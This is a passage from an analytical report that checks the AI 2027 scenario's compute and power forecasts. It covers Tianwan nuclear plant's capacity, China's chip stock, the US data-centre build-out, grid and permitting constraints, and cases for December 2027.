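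The scenario's chart of Chinese compute shows the zone's share reaching 70% by December 2027, but gives no power figure for that month. If China had 10% to 13% of the world's 100 million H100e, and 70% of those were in the zone, the zone would have 7 to 9 million. At the August figure of 800 W each, they would draw 5.6 to 7.3 GW.

### Tianwan's reactors

Tianwan is on the coast of Jiangsu province, in the city of Lianyungang. The plant belongs to a joint venture in which China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) holds 50%.

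| Units | Design | Gross capacity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Russian VVER | About 4.4 GW together | Running |
| 5 and 6 | Chinese ACPR1000 | 1.118 GW each | Running |
| 7 | Russian VVER-1200 | 1.265 GW | Running |
| 8 | Russian VVER-1200 | 1.265 GW | In testing |

The first four units entered commercial operation between 2007 and 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Key commissioning tests completed at Tianwan 7*. People's Daily Online's *田湾核电6号机组具备商运条件* (2021) gives the capacity of units 5 and 6, and Global Times' *China’s Tianwan Nuclear Power Plant Unit 7 completes nuclear fuel loading* gives that of units 7 and 8. UNIAN's *Китай добудував циклопічну АЕС, що стала найбільшою у світі* gives 7.9 GW for seven units and about 9.1 GW for eight. Subtracting the capacity of units 5 to 7 from 7.9 GW leaves 4.4 GW for the first four.

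World Nuclear News' *Seventh unit at Tianwan site commissioned* (2026) reported on 1 December that CNNC had announced the start of Unit 7's commercial operation. Unit 8 had finished its hot tests and received its first fuel by late November, according to World Nuclear News' *Tianwan moves step closer to becoming world's biggest nuclear power plant* (2026). Its start-up is planned for the first quarter of 2027, according to Interfax's *В Китае ввели в эксплуатацию энергоблок №7 АЭС "Тяньвань"* (2026), and commercial operation should follow later that year.

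In its mid-2026 chapter, AI 2027 calls Tianwan "the largest nuclear power plant in the world". At that time, Tianwan had six units with a total capacity of 6.6 GW. Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant has an installed capacity of 8.2 GW, more than Tianwan has even now. Tianwan should become the largest by installed capacity in 2027, when unit 8 starts operating.

Tianwan was already ahead of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa if only reactors in use are counted. Antena 3's *Ce mai mare centrală nucleară din lume a mai pornit un reactor*, citing the South China Morning Post, notes that most of the Japanese plant's reactors have been idle since the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The error doesn't affect the zone's electricity supply, because even six units produce far more than 2 GW.

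A plant can sell slightly less than its gross capacity because its pumps and other equipment use some of the power. Enerdata's *1.2 GW Tianwan-7 nuclear reactor enters commissioning stage (China)* rates unit 7 at 1,171 MW, 7% below its gross capacity. If the other units lose the same proportion, seven units can supply about 7.3 GW and eight about 8.4 GW.

### How much of the plant's output the zone would take

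CNNC expects all eight units to generate more than 70 TWh a year, an average of 8 GW. TMTPost's *中国核电投资控股的田湾核电8号机组全面转入调试阶段* puts the combined yearly output of units 7 and 8 at 18.8 TWh, or about 9.4 TWh each, so the plant should generate about 61 TWh a year until unit 8 starts.

| | February 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Zone's peak facility power | 2 GW | 4 GW |
| Units in service | 7 | 8, if unit 8 is on time |
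| Share of the power the plant can supply | 27% | 47% |
| Share of its yearly output, at a load factor of 70% | 20% | 35% |
| Share of its yearly output, at full power all year | 29% | 50% |

If unit 8 were late, the zone's 4 GW would be about 55% of what the other seven units could supply. The plant could still meet that demand, but it would have less power left for other customers.

Those customers are on the public grid. TASS's *Tianwan NPP Unit 7 put into commercial operation* quotes Rosatom, the Russian state company that designed the reactor, as saying unit 7 supplies the national grid at a rate set by the authorities. Global Times' *Tianwan nuclear power plant Unit 7 in China-Russia cooperation project* describes the plant as part of the energy supply of East China, a heavily industrial region.

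The government could limit the effect on the region by giving the zone the output of the newest reactors, units 7 and 8, because the region does not yet depend on them. Together they will generate an average of about 2.1 GW, enough for the February load. However, unit 8 will not be ready for commercial operation by February, and unit 7 alone can supply only 1.17 GW. The remaining 0.8 GW or so would have to come from the older units or the grid.

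The zone would also need a grid connection, because reactors stop for refuelling, usually for several weeks at a time. The planned 70 TWh is 88% of what the eight units could generate without interruption, which is equivalent to about one unit being out of service at any time. The other seven could easily supply 4 GW if the zone could draw on all of them. If engineers wired the zone directly to two reactors, each refuelling would cut off about half its power.

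A fault or a safety order could stop several reactors at once, so a site meant to train models without interruption needs backup for most of its load. On-site turbines or generators could provide it, but a strong link to the regional grid would be simpler. At Colossus 2, SpaceX uses a 500-kilovolt connection for about 1 GW. A 4 GW zone would need several circuits of that size and matching substations, which take up space and are visible from above.

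The sea could cool the zone. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so the zone would have to remove up to 4 GW. Reactors like these turn about a third of their heat into electricity and release the rest, which is about 18 GW for eight units. The zone would therefore add a little over a fifth to the heat the site already has to remove. The engineering looks feasible, but it would require new intakes or cooling towers and possibly a new environmental review.

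### China's chips in mid-2026

The scenario's 3 million H100e for mid-2026 include 1.5 million from the previous year. The table below lists the chips that AI Futures Project expected China to add in that period. The last column uses the same chip numbers but different values for the performance of each chip.

| Source | Chips | H100e in the scenario | H100e recounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 | 150,000 to 300,000 |
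| Huawei 910Cs | 2M | 800,000 | About 1.6M |
| Legal imports, such as Nvidia's H20 | About 1M | 250,000 | About 150,000 |
| Total | | 1.5M | 1.9M to 2.0M |

The scenario counts each GB300 as 7.5 H100e. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 work out to 2.5 H100e per chip of this type. Even if "GB300" means a unit with two chips, 60,000 of them equal only 300,000 H100e. The recount assumes that all legally imported chips are H20s, which Epoch AI counts as 0.15 H100e each. The chip model matters more than the number of chips, because a million H200s would count as about a million H100e by Dean's measure.

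The value assigned to a Huawei 910C has the largest effect. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of these chips. This check assumes that the whole system performs about 300 petaFLOP/s (a measure of computing speed) on 16-bit numbers and draws about 560 kW. Both are round values that an auditor should replace with Huawei's specifications. Dean rates an H100 at 1 petaFLOP/s, so the system equals 300 H100e, or 0.78 per chip. The scenario uses 0.4. A 910C combines two processor dies, so the scenario may have counted dies instead of complete chips.

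In that case, the scenario's 800,000 H100e would take about 1 million complete 910Cs. An auditor therefore needs to know whether a report of Huawei's production counts dies or chips before comparing it with the 2 million, because confusing the two units would make an accurate forecast look wrong by a factor of two.

No official count exists for smuggled chips, so checking the national total is more useful than checking each source. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites a Chinese industry conference's figure of 788 exaFLOP/s of 16-bit AI computing capacity in June 2025. This equals about 0.8 million H100e, roughly half the scenario's 1.5 million for that time. The research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaFLOP/s by the end of 2025 and 2,782 by 2028. If capacity grew at a steady rate between those dates, China would have had about 1.2 million H100e in mid-2026.

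Estimates of China's share give higher results. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States hosted about three-quarters of AI supercomputers, with China second. Tao cites an Epoch AI estimate of 70% for the United States and roughly 15% for China. Tao also cites the research organisation RAND, which put the American advantage in high-performance clusters at up to ten times. That would leave China with as little as 7% if the American share is 70%. The table below applies these shares to the running world stock estimated earlier, about 26 million H100e in mid-2026 and 42 million at year-end.

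| Basis | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario, with the stock doubling every year | 3M H100e | 4.2M |
| Chinese total and IDC's growth forecast | 1.2M | 1.4M |
| 7% of the world stock | 1.8M | 2.9M |
| 15% of the world stock | 3.9M | 6.3M |

The scenario's 3 million is plausible but in the upper half of the range. The Chinese total may be too low because it could leave out smuggled chips and some private clusters, and IDC made its forecast in 2025. The 15% share may be too high for 2026 if American companies have since expanded faster.

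For this test, an auditor should count only hardware inside China. Dean estimated that China used about half of the AI hardware owned by the "rest of the world", much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. A Chinese company can rent those chips to train a model, but they cannot fill a data centre in Jiangsu unless someone brings them into China.

At the low end of these estimates, China would have 1.4 million H100e at the end of 2026, fewer than the 2 million planned for the zone, so the zone could not exist in its February form. If China had 2.9 million, the zone would need about 70% of the national stock instead of 40%.

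*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* criticises the compute supplement for almost ignoring China in its production forecast, and cites CloudMatrix as evidence that Huawei can build systems to rival Nvidia's. The criticism is partly fair, because Dean based his forecast of world production on TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix and did not model Chinese factories separately. But he included Chinese chips when he divided the world's hardware among owners, and Huawei supplies more than half of the scenario's new Chinese compute. If China produced more chips, the zone could reach its chip count more easily, but its power figures would be harder to meet.

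### The zone's power with Huawei hardware

With the CloudMatrix values above, each H100e needs about 1,870 W of IT power, 2.2 times as much as at Colossus 2. At a PUE of 1.14, that is about 2,130 W of facility power. The scenario allows 1,000 W in February and 800 W in August.

The next table applies four power requirements to the zone's hardware. The mixed case uses the scenario's breakdown of new Chinese compute, in which Huawei supplies 53%. For the rest, it uses the 970 W requirement of an efficient site with recent Nvidia chips.

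| Hardware in the zone | Facility power per H100e | 2M H100e | 5M H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 1,000 W, then 800 W | 2 GW | 4 GW |
| All recent Nvidia chips | 970 W | 1.9 GW | 4.9 GW |
| 53% Huawei | 1,590 W | 3.2 GW | 7.9 GW |
| All Huawei | 2,130 W | 4.3 GW | 10.6 GW |

A zone that ran entirely on Huawei's systems would need more power in August than all eight reactors can generate. In the mixed case, it would need nearly all the power the plant can supply. The real figures could be higher, because the H20 uses a lot of power per H100e, or lower if Huawei's newer chips are more efficient.

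Running the calculation in reverse shows how little compute the scenario's power would support. With only Huawei hardware, 2 GW would run 0.9 million H100e and 4 GW would run 1.9 million. In the mixed case, 2 GW would run 1.3 million and 4 GW would run 2.5 million. An auditor who measured 4 GW at a Chinese site should therefore not conclude that it held 5 million H100e.

This also affects the scenario's claim that in mid-2026 the zone has enough power for the largest cluster in the world. An American campus with half the electricity could still have more compute, measured in H100e.

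### Chinese policy and the largest known sites

Chinese policy supports large AI data centres, but not necessarily on the east coast. Since 2022, under the national "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme, the government has encouraged companies to process data from the crowded eastern provinces in western and northern regions, which have more land and cheaper electricity. Some hubs are in the east, for work that needs fast responses. Models can be trained far from their users, so training is the kind of work the programme would send west.

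In 2026, the Chinese government began to plan computing and electricity together. Global Neighbours' *China's AI boom is rewiring its power grid* reports that the idea entered the government's work report in March, along with a call for "ultra-large intelligent computing clusters". On 8 May, four government bodies issued a joint action plan to give AI a secure, green and economical energy supply by 2027. Both documents make a project like the zone easier to imagine, but they call for more than one cluster, while the scenario's zone takes most of the country's new chips.

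Nuclear companies have shown interest in supplying data centres. In September, an executive at the Changjiang nuclear plant told Global Times (*Hualong One nuclear power unit goes commercial in Hainan*) that the island province of Hainan had enough electricity for a computing centre, but that building one would depend on national plans. The centre did not yet exist, and Hainan is more than 1,500 km from Tianwan.

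The largest Chinese sites in Epoch AI's data are VNET's campus at Ulanqab (221 MW), Alibaba's at Zhangbei (169 MW) and Huawei's at Horinger (150 MW). Ulanqab and Horinger are in Inner Mongolia, and Zhangbei is north-west of Beijing, so all three fit the policy of building away from the crowded east.

If these figures are for IT power, as in Epoch AI's ranking of the largest sites, Ulanqab has about 0.31 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. The zone's 2 GW is more than six times that. Ulanqab would also have less than a quarter of the 946 MW of IT power that Colossus 2 had in June 2026.

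The comparison is weaker than it looks because most sites in the dataset are American. Chinese companies disclose less in English, and people have to know about a site before they can look for it in satellite images. The dataset could easily be missing a Chinese campus twice the size of Ulanqab, though a 2 GW campus would be much harder to miss.

According to Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, data centres accounted for 1.2% of the country's power demand in 2025, when total consumption exceeded 10,000 TWh. That is about 120 TWh, or an average of 14 GW. At a load factor of 70%, the zone would draw an average of 1.4 GW in February 2027 and 2.8 GW in August. The August figure is a fifth of the average draw of all Chinese data centres in 2025.

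### Why China could build the zone, and why it might not

The zone would be a minor addition to China's grid. Epoch AI equates 30 GW with about 2.5% of China's average power generation, so 4 GW is about 0.3%. Rystad Energy expects China's electricity consumption to grow by 3.9% a year through 2030, which would add about 390 TWh in the first year from a base of 10,000 TWh. The zone would use 35 TWh if it ran at 4 GW all year, or about 9% of that increase.

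The country is also adding nuclear capacity quickly. According to Global Times, it added 3.62 GW in the first half of 2026, almost as much as the zone's August load, and had 66 GW in operation by the end of June. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China* reports that the state-approved plan for 2026 to 2030 aims for 110 GW by 2030. An auditor should be careful with the 120 GW that Chinese media have given for the end of 2025. It must include reactors that were not yet running, because the association puts operating capacity then at about 62 GW, with another 43 GW under construction.

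New reactors would still come too late for the scenario. Unit 7 at Tianwan took five and a half years from the start of construction to commercial operation. Unit 3 at Changjiang, which uses a Chinese design, took about as long, judging by the start date in World Nuclear News' *New Chinese reactors reach start-up milestones*. The zone is feasible by 2027 only because its power plant already exists. The data centre could be built much faster, since xAI built most of a gigawatt at Colossus 2 in under sixteen months.

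The Chinese state could allocate electricity, land and chips to one site more easily than an American company could. State-owned firms control the plant and the grid, and the authorities already set the price of the plant's electricity. An order to prioritise one data centre would be unusual, but private customers could not easily block it.

The same grid also gives China little reason to build at Tianwan. The World Nuclear Association describes long-distance lines of up to 1,000 kilovolts, and UNIAN reports plans to send electricity from a giant hydroelectric project in Tibet to data centres in the east. With lines like these, a data centre can get steady power without being next to a reactor. AI 2027 mentions Tianwan's size but does not explain why China chooses it over other sites. Having enough power at the plant is therefore only weak evidence that China would build there.

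Tianwan has security disadvantages too. Six of its eight units use Russian designs, and a Russian plant supplied the fuel for unit 8. In the scenario, Russian spies try to steal the leading American model, so China would have reason to worry about foreign specialists next to its most secret laboratory. Putting most of the country's compute in one place would also give an enemy a single target, although an attack beside eight reactors would be extremely dangerous.

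The chip shortage also weakens the case for building so much power capacity early, because a company that cannot buy enough Nvidia hardware gains little from an empty 2 GW site. The zone makes more sense for a government that expects Huawei's production to grow quickly and accepts the lower efficiency of Huawei's chips, but in that case the scenario's power figures are too low.

The first part of the mid-2026 claim is therefore true only of generating capacity. Tianwan had 6.6 GW of reactors, several times what the largest American campus needed. But for power to be "in place", a data centre also needs substations and cables at the site, and there is no public evidence of either for a project like the zone. An auditor should record the supply as possible and the zone as unconfirmed, and should not treat the new reactors as evidence of the zone.

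### Signs that would reveal such a site

A 2 GW data centre would be difficult to hide from satellites. At the pace of Colossus 2, work would have started in 2025, and most of the buildings would be standing by December 2026. At Colossus 2, analysts counted 121 chillers for about 200 MW of IT power. A site with 2 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.3 would need more than 900 chillers of that size. Seawater cooling would need fewer chillers, but it would involve other visible construction, such as new intake channels and pumping stations.

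An analyst could mistake a solar project beside the plant for evidence of the zone. CNNC's solar subsidiary is building the 2 GW project in the area where the plant discharges warm water, according to SMM's *CNNC Begins Grid Connection for 2 GW Tidal Flat PV Project* (2026), so construction, new cables and a figure of 2 GW at Tianwan could all come from it. The solar farm would be a poor power source for the zone, because its expected output of 2.2 TWh a year averages only 0.25 GW. The developer describes the solar farm and the reactors as one energy base of more than 10 GW, which overstates the steady supply by about 2 GW.

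Electricity records could provide a second kind of evidence, because an auditor can compare what the reactors generate with what the plant sends to the grid. Based on unit 7's ratings, the plant itself uses about 7% of what it generates. If a 2 GW data centre running at a 70% load factor drew its power directly from seven units, the gap would rise to about 27%. If the zone bought its electricity through the grid, the plant's figures would not change, and the auditor would have to look for new high-voltage lines, orders for large transformers, or a sudden rise in electricity use around Lianyungang.

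Chip deliveries would be the best evidence that the site was more than empty buildings. Supplying two million H100e would take about 2.6 million 910Cs, or nearly 6,700 CloudMatrix systems. That is more than Huawei makes in a year in the scenario, so other Chinese companies should have trouble getting the same chips. If they could still buy them freely in early 2027, the zone would probably not be filling up on the scenario's schedule, whatever the satellite images showed.

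## Test whether the December 2027 figures can still be reached

For December 2027, the forecast gives peak facility power of 10 GW for the leading developer, 60 GW for the world and 50 GW for the United States. The table below shows how much power would have to grow in twelve months to reach each figure.

| Peak facility power | Added in 2025 | Added in 2026 | Level at the end of 2026 | Needed in 2027 |
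|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, to reach 10 GW | 1.7 GW | 2.7 to 4.0 GW | 5.2 to 6.5 GW | 3.5 to 4.8 GW |
| World, to reach 60 GW | About 16 GW | 21 GW | 45 GW | 15 GW |
| United States, to reach 50 GW | At most 8.5 GW | At most 14 GW | 25 GW | 25 GW |

The world's 2025 figure assumes that a little over 5 million H100e were running at the end of 2024, each drawing 1,500 W. The American additions cover all data centres, so they are upper limits for AI.

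The world could reach 60 GW by adding less than it did in 2026. The United States would have to add almost twice as much as it did in 2026 to reach its figure. OpenAI would have to add slightly less than it did in 2026 if it starts from 6.5 GW, or 1.8 times as much as in 2026 if it starts from 5.2 GW.

### What the campuses are due to add

Epoch AI's September 2026 site timelines give dates and sizes for 86 sites. The next table adds up their IT power by user, counting each shared site in full for every company that uses it.

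| User | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Added in 2027 | Due on 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.2 GW | 4.7 GW | 1.4 GW | 1.1 GW |
| Anthropic | 3.3 GW | 4.2 GW | 0.9 GW | None |
| Google DeepMind | 2.7 GW | 4.3 GW | 1.6 GW | None |
| Meta | 2.8 GW | 3.3 GW | 0.4 GW | 1.7 GW |
| All 86 sites | 16.1 GW | 23.0 GW | 6.9 GW | 3.0 GW |

The sites were due to add 9.7 GW in 2026 and 6.9 GW in 2027. The 2027 figure excludes four expansions dated 1 January 2028, which is probably a round date for the turn of the year. Including them would raise the 2027 additions to 9.9 GW, so the apparent slowdown may only reflect how the expansions were dated.

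The dataset could also be missing sites that will open in 2027, because it includes a planned site only after construction has started. It is probably missing few large ones, though. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Epoch's sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, so a campus that starts construction in January 2027 would have to be built faster than any of them to open by December.

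Most of Stargate's planned capacity is due too late to count towards the forecast's December 2027 figures. Only Abilene, Shackelford County and Lordstown are due before 2028, and together they would provide 1.5 GW of the 6.9 GW of IT power planned for the seven American sites. The other four are due at the end of 2028.

QTS, a data-centre landlord, is due to have 1,133 MW of IT power at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, by November 2027, but the site has no listed user. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that is 1.6 GW of facility power, enough to change the ranking of developers if one company rents all of it.

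### The largest single campuses

| Date | Campus | Projected IT power |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 1,676 MW |
| March 2028 | New Carlisle | 1,925 MW |
| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

On this schedule, no campus passes 2 GW of IT power until May 2028, although Colossus 2 would do so sooner under Musk's much faster plan. Epoch AI had expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027, but a delay there pushed about 1.5 GW of IT power past the end of 2027.

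The record for campus power capacity has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since mid-2024. At that rate, the largest campus would reach about 3.4 GW at the end of 2027, more than twice the capacity planned for Colossus 2. Epoch AI cautions that the trend rests on only six records and that growth may or may not actually slow.

OpenBrain's 10 GW is spread over a network, so it does not need a record campus. At a PUE of 1.3, that is 7.7 GW of IT power, or five campuses the size planned for Colossus 2. The slower growth of single sites is a bigger problem for the Chinese zone, which draws 4 GW in the story by August 2027. The largest Chinese campus in the dataset, at Ulanqab, is due to reach 700 MW of IT power in September 2027, or about 1 GW for the whole facility.

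### How much arrives on time

According to Goldman Sachs, about 72% of the American data centres scheduled to open within four quarters have historically opened on time. In May 2026 it expected about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year to open on time, and 50% of the capacity scheduled for the next two years. Shortages of labour and equipment are the most common causes of delay.

Many developers are also new to the business. Data Center Richness reports that Aurora Energy Research is tracking 277 GW of planned capacity, of which 145 GW belongs to companies that have never run a data centre.

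An auditor applying these rates can easily discount for delays twice. Goldman Sachs lists 36.3 GW of "scheduled" additions in the United States for 2027. Adding these to the 59 GW expected at the end of 2026 gives 95 GW, its forecast for the end of 2027, and that forecast already allows for delays. Halving the 36.3 GW would therefore discount the same delays again.

A low on-time rate also reduces a year's additions less than it might seem to, because late projects from the previous year are added too. If every expansion in Epoch AI's timelines from September 2026 onwards were four months late, 3.3 GW of IT power would move from 2027 into 2028, but 2.8 GW would move from 2026 into 2027. The additions in 2027 would fall only from 6.9 to 6.4 GW.

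Growth drops sharply only if delays get longer. If the 2026 expansions arrive on time and the 2027 expansions are four months late, 2027 additions fall to 3.6 GW, or 52% of the scheduled amount. This is close to Goldman Sachs' 50% and makes a reasonable low case.

### Grid connections and on-site power

Before a large data centre can connect to the grid, the grid operator studies whether existing lines and power plants can carry the load, and the utility builds whatever is missing. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* estimates that the American grid has never connected more than about 10 GW of new data-centre demand in a year. Goldman Sachs' 36.3 GW of capacity would draw about 25 GW at its assumed 70% utilisation, so more than half of that demand would need on-site power or much faster grid connections.

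Companies have announced 124 GW of on-site gas plants for data centres, but BloombergNEF could match only 56% of that to a target date. A finished data centre can be held up if its gas plant lacks turbines, a pipeline or an air permit. According to Cleanview, New Mexico blocked the pipeline for a 2.45 GW plant at Stargate's campus there, which will probably miss its 2027 target. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW plant. Seven of the nine blocks of computing capacity Nebius promised Microsoft depend on that plant.

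Data centres need transformers with either source of power, to convert high-voltage electricity to the voltage that the buildings use. FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* cites lead times of up to five years in some markets, but this figure is second-hand and describes the worst cases. Even with a two-year wait, a transformer ordered now would arrive after December 2027, so developers must already have ordered most of the transformers they need for 2027, or find them used or in stock.

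### Chips and memory

Every AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so a shortage of either limits production. Dean assumed that raw capacity for both would double each year, which was more optimistic than the manufacturers' projections. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity 1.6 times a year, and SK Hynix expected demand for memory to grow at the same rate. The computing power of chips sold has since grown about 2.5 times a year, slightly faster than Dean's forecast for production, so by late 2026 neither memory nor packaging had held the industry below the forecast.

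Chip supply is unlikely to stop the world from reaching 60 GW. At the end of 2026, companies will have an estimated 11 million H100e that they have bought but are not yet running. At 970 to 1,190 W each, these need 11 to 13 GW of facility power, which is most of the 15 GW still required.

New chips may also need much less power per H100e than those at Colossus 2. In June, Epoch AI projected 3.5 million H100e at QTS Cedar Rapids and 2.0 million at Goodnight, a Google campus in Texas, both in late 2027. Dividing the sites' IT power by these numbers gives about 320 and 500 W per H100e, compared with 850 W at Colossus 2. At a PUE of 1.3, the whole facilities would need about 420 and 650 W per H100e. Dean's 550 W for 2027 hardware may therefore be about right, although his figures for earlier chips were too low. The power and chip estimates come from different months, so the ratios are rough.

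### Finance

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the 15 GW still missing worldwide would cost $750 billion. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is close to $1 trillion a year, so the forecast does not require more money than companies already spend.

In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to cover the difference, and a project could stop because lenders lost confidence.

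Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, whereas The Information describes capital as the primary bottleneck. Epoch AI's view is more convincing for December 2027, because a campus due by then should already have its financing. A credit squeeze in 2027 would mainly reduce the capacity that opens in 2028, unless it became severe enough to stop work on half-built sites.

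### The Texas pause and other restrictions

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre trying to connect to the main Texas grid and a pause on new connections until the audit was complete. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists what developers must disclose, including their financing, owners, expected power use and on-site generation. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) gives a count of more than 1,800 projects in the queue.

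ERCOT, the grid operator, also postponed "Batch Zero", its first study of how much power it could allocate across a group of large projects. To enter, most developers had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $50 million for a 1 GW campus, about 0.1% of Huang's estimate of the campus's cost, so this requirement alone would not deter many speculative projects.

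In August, ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). The order still concerned dealmakers on 9 November, when *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026) opened with it. Kern's headline of 25 November mentions a first permit "after the freeze", for a SpaceX project. Some approvals may therefore have resumed, but one permit does not show that the whole queue is moving.

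The pause should have a limited effect on 2027 capacity. A typical data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build once permitted, so a project still waiting for approval in August 2026 was unlikely to be running by December 2027 anyway. The main risk is to campuses already under construction that lack final approval for their grid connection. Texas sites account for 2.1 GW of the 6.9 GW of IT power due in 2027, mostly at Goodnight, Shackelford County and Microsoft's expansion at Abilene.

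Some of these sites may be exempt. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) says the order may not cover sites that rely entirely on their own generators, or those in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region. Goodnight is in the Panhandle, which is partly outside that region.

The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new data-centre applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. This pause, too, affects later years more than 2027.

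### Three cases for December 2027

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's IT power at the end of 2026 | 4 GW | 4.5 GW | 5 GW |
| IT power OpenAI adds in 2027 | 1.1 GW | 2.5 GW | 5 GW |
| OpenAI's facility power in December 2027 | 6.6 GW | 9.1 GW | 13 GW |
| Growth in the world's AI power in 2027 | 22% | 43% | 88% |
| World facility power in December 2027 | 55 GW | 64 GW | 84 GW |
| United States facility power in December 2027 | 31 GW | 36 GW | 47 GW |

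In the low case, delays lengthen and only half of the scheduled additions arrive. In the middle case, the additions match the schedule, either because projects are on time or because late ones from 2026 replace those that slip into 2028. The high case assumes the world's AI power grows as fast as it did in 2026 and OpenAI meets its forecast of at least 10 GW in 2027, which this report takes to mean IT power.

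The low and middle cases for OpenAI start from the 1.3 GW that its listed sites are due to add if shared sites are split equally. Those sites probably make up 45% to 60% of its capacity, which implies total additions of 2.1 to 2.8 GW. The low case uses half of the lower value, and the middle case uses roughly the midpoint. All cases convert OpenAI's IT power using a PUE of 1.3.

Every case starts with world power at 45 GW and keeps the American share at 56%. Gartner's forecast of 258 TWh for AI servers in 2027 provides a check on the middle case. It converts to about 66 GW, using the same PUE and load factor as before and assuming growth continues at the same rate.

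The world will therefore probably pass 60 GW. An error in the estimate for late 2026 is a bigger risk to this conclusion than slow construction in 2027. If the true starting level is 36 GW, the bottom of the range estimated from electricity use, growth of 43% would bring the total to only 51 GW.

OpenAI is somewhat less likely than not to reach 10 GW by December 2027, a figure between the middle and high cases. FutureSearch's forecast of 2.2 GW is much too low because it counts mainly Stargate sites. OpenAI reported 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, of which the Stargate site at Abilene provided only about 0.2 GW.

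Another developer could reach 10 GW first. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027, which is 9.1 to 10.4 GW of facility power if those figures are for IT power. Anthropic's listed sites add less than 1 GW in 2027, so it would need most of the 3.5 GW from Google and Broadcom within the year. Because more than one developer could reach 10 GW, the chance that at least one does is roughly even.

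The American figure is the least likely of the three. AI would have to account for 25 GW, or 69%, of the 36.3 GW that Goldman Sachs expects the United States to add in 2027. Those additions would be more than two and a half times the 2026 total. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need only 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, a level they have probably reached a year early. Dean's 50 GW is easier to reach if it counts data centres that American companies own abroad. With 71% of the world's AI power, those companies would have 45 GW in the middle case and 60 GW in the high case.

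### What depends on faster AI progress

Only about 3 GW of the 62 GW world total depends on what the scenario assumes about AI. Without the gain of about 9% that Dean expected from AI-assisted chip design, factories would make 5 million fewer H100e in 2027, and the total would be about 59 GW. That remaining power comes from ordinary growth in factories and data centres.

The leading company's 10 GW depends much more on the story. Dean expected it to own 6% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, partly as specialised chips that AI helped design. That hardware would need 3.3 GW at 550 W per H100e. He also expected the company's lead to compound, and its revenue to triple to $140 billion in 2027 as businesses paid for AI agents that work like remote employees. Its 10 GW is about 17% of the world's 60 GW, whereas OpenAI has 14% in the middle case.

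Faster AI progress during 2027 could do little to increase the data-centre capacity built that year. If a breakthrough in March persuaded investors to fund a new campus, builders would have nine months to finish it by December, less time than the fastest sites in Epoch AI's data took. A leading developer could still gain power quickly by renting sites from other companies, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, but this would not increase the world total.

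### Readings to take in early 2027

| Reading | Supports a higher estimate | Supports a lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's IT power at the end of 2026 | Above 5 GW | Below 4 GW |
| IT power added at the 86 sites from January to March | More than 2.2 GW | Less than 1.1 GW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, due to reach 737 MW in February | On time | Still at 369 MW in June |
| American data-centre capacity added from January to March | About 9 GW | About 2 GW, as in early 2026 |
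| ERCOT's Batch Zero study | Restarts soon after the audit | Still has no date in spring |

OpenAI's total would be the most useful figure to have, because it would remove most of the uncertainty about the starting point. The Texas study is the least useful for December 2027 because it mainly affects later projects.

The 2.2 GW due from January to March includes 585 MW at Colossus 2, but Epoch AI estimated that about 300 MW of this was already running by late November. An auditor should subtract that 300 MW from the 2.2 GW, which leaves 1.9 GW.

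Even good readings in spring would leave the year-end total uncertain, because about 2.3 GW of the 6.9 GW is due between October and December. That includes 800 MW at Goodnight on 1 October and 685 MW at QTS Cedar Rapids in mid-November. A three-month delay at those two sites would move almost 1.5 GW of IT power into 2028.
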